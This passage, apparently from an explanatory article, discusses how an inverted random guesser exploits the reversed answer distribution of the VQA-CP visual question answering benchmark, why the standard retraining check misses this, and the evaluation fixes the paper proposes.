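| Ordinary network, top answer forbidden | 82.4 | 27.6 | 22.3 | 44.1 |
| Inverted random guesser | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 55.4 |

The guesser beats every published method on yes/no questions and on numbers. Its 40-point lead over the ordinary network on yes/no questions is real on this test set and, with thousands of test questions, would be significant in any paired test. But the lead depends on knowing that the test answers are roughly the reverse of the training answers, which no developer would know about a new dataset. Most of the published methods also exploited this pattern, by design or by accident. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so many researchers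 had tuned on the test set, which favours methods that exploit the pattern.

The usual safeguard also failed. To check that a method still worked on ordinary data, researchers retrained it on the original dataset, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common. The inverted guesser gets 64.1% of the yes/no questions right there, and an ordinary guesser, which follows the training frequencies, gets 65.6%, so the trick looks harmless. The paper recommends testing the same trained model, without retraining, on 8,000 questions held out from the VQA-CP training data, where the inverted guesser scores 15 points below the ordinary one. It also recommends reporting the "other" questions separately, because random guessing almost never answers them correctly.
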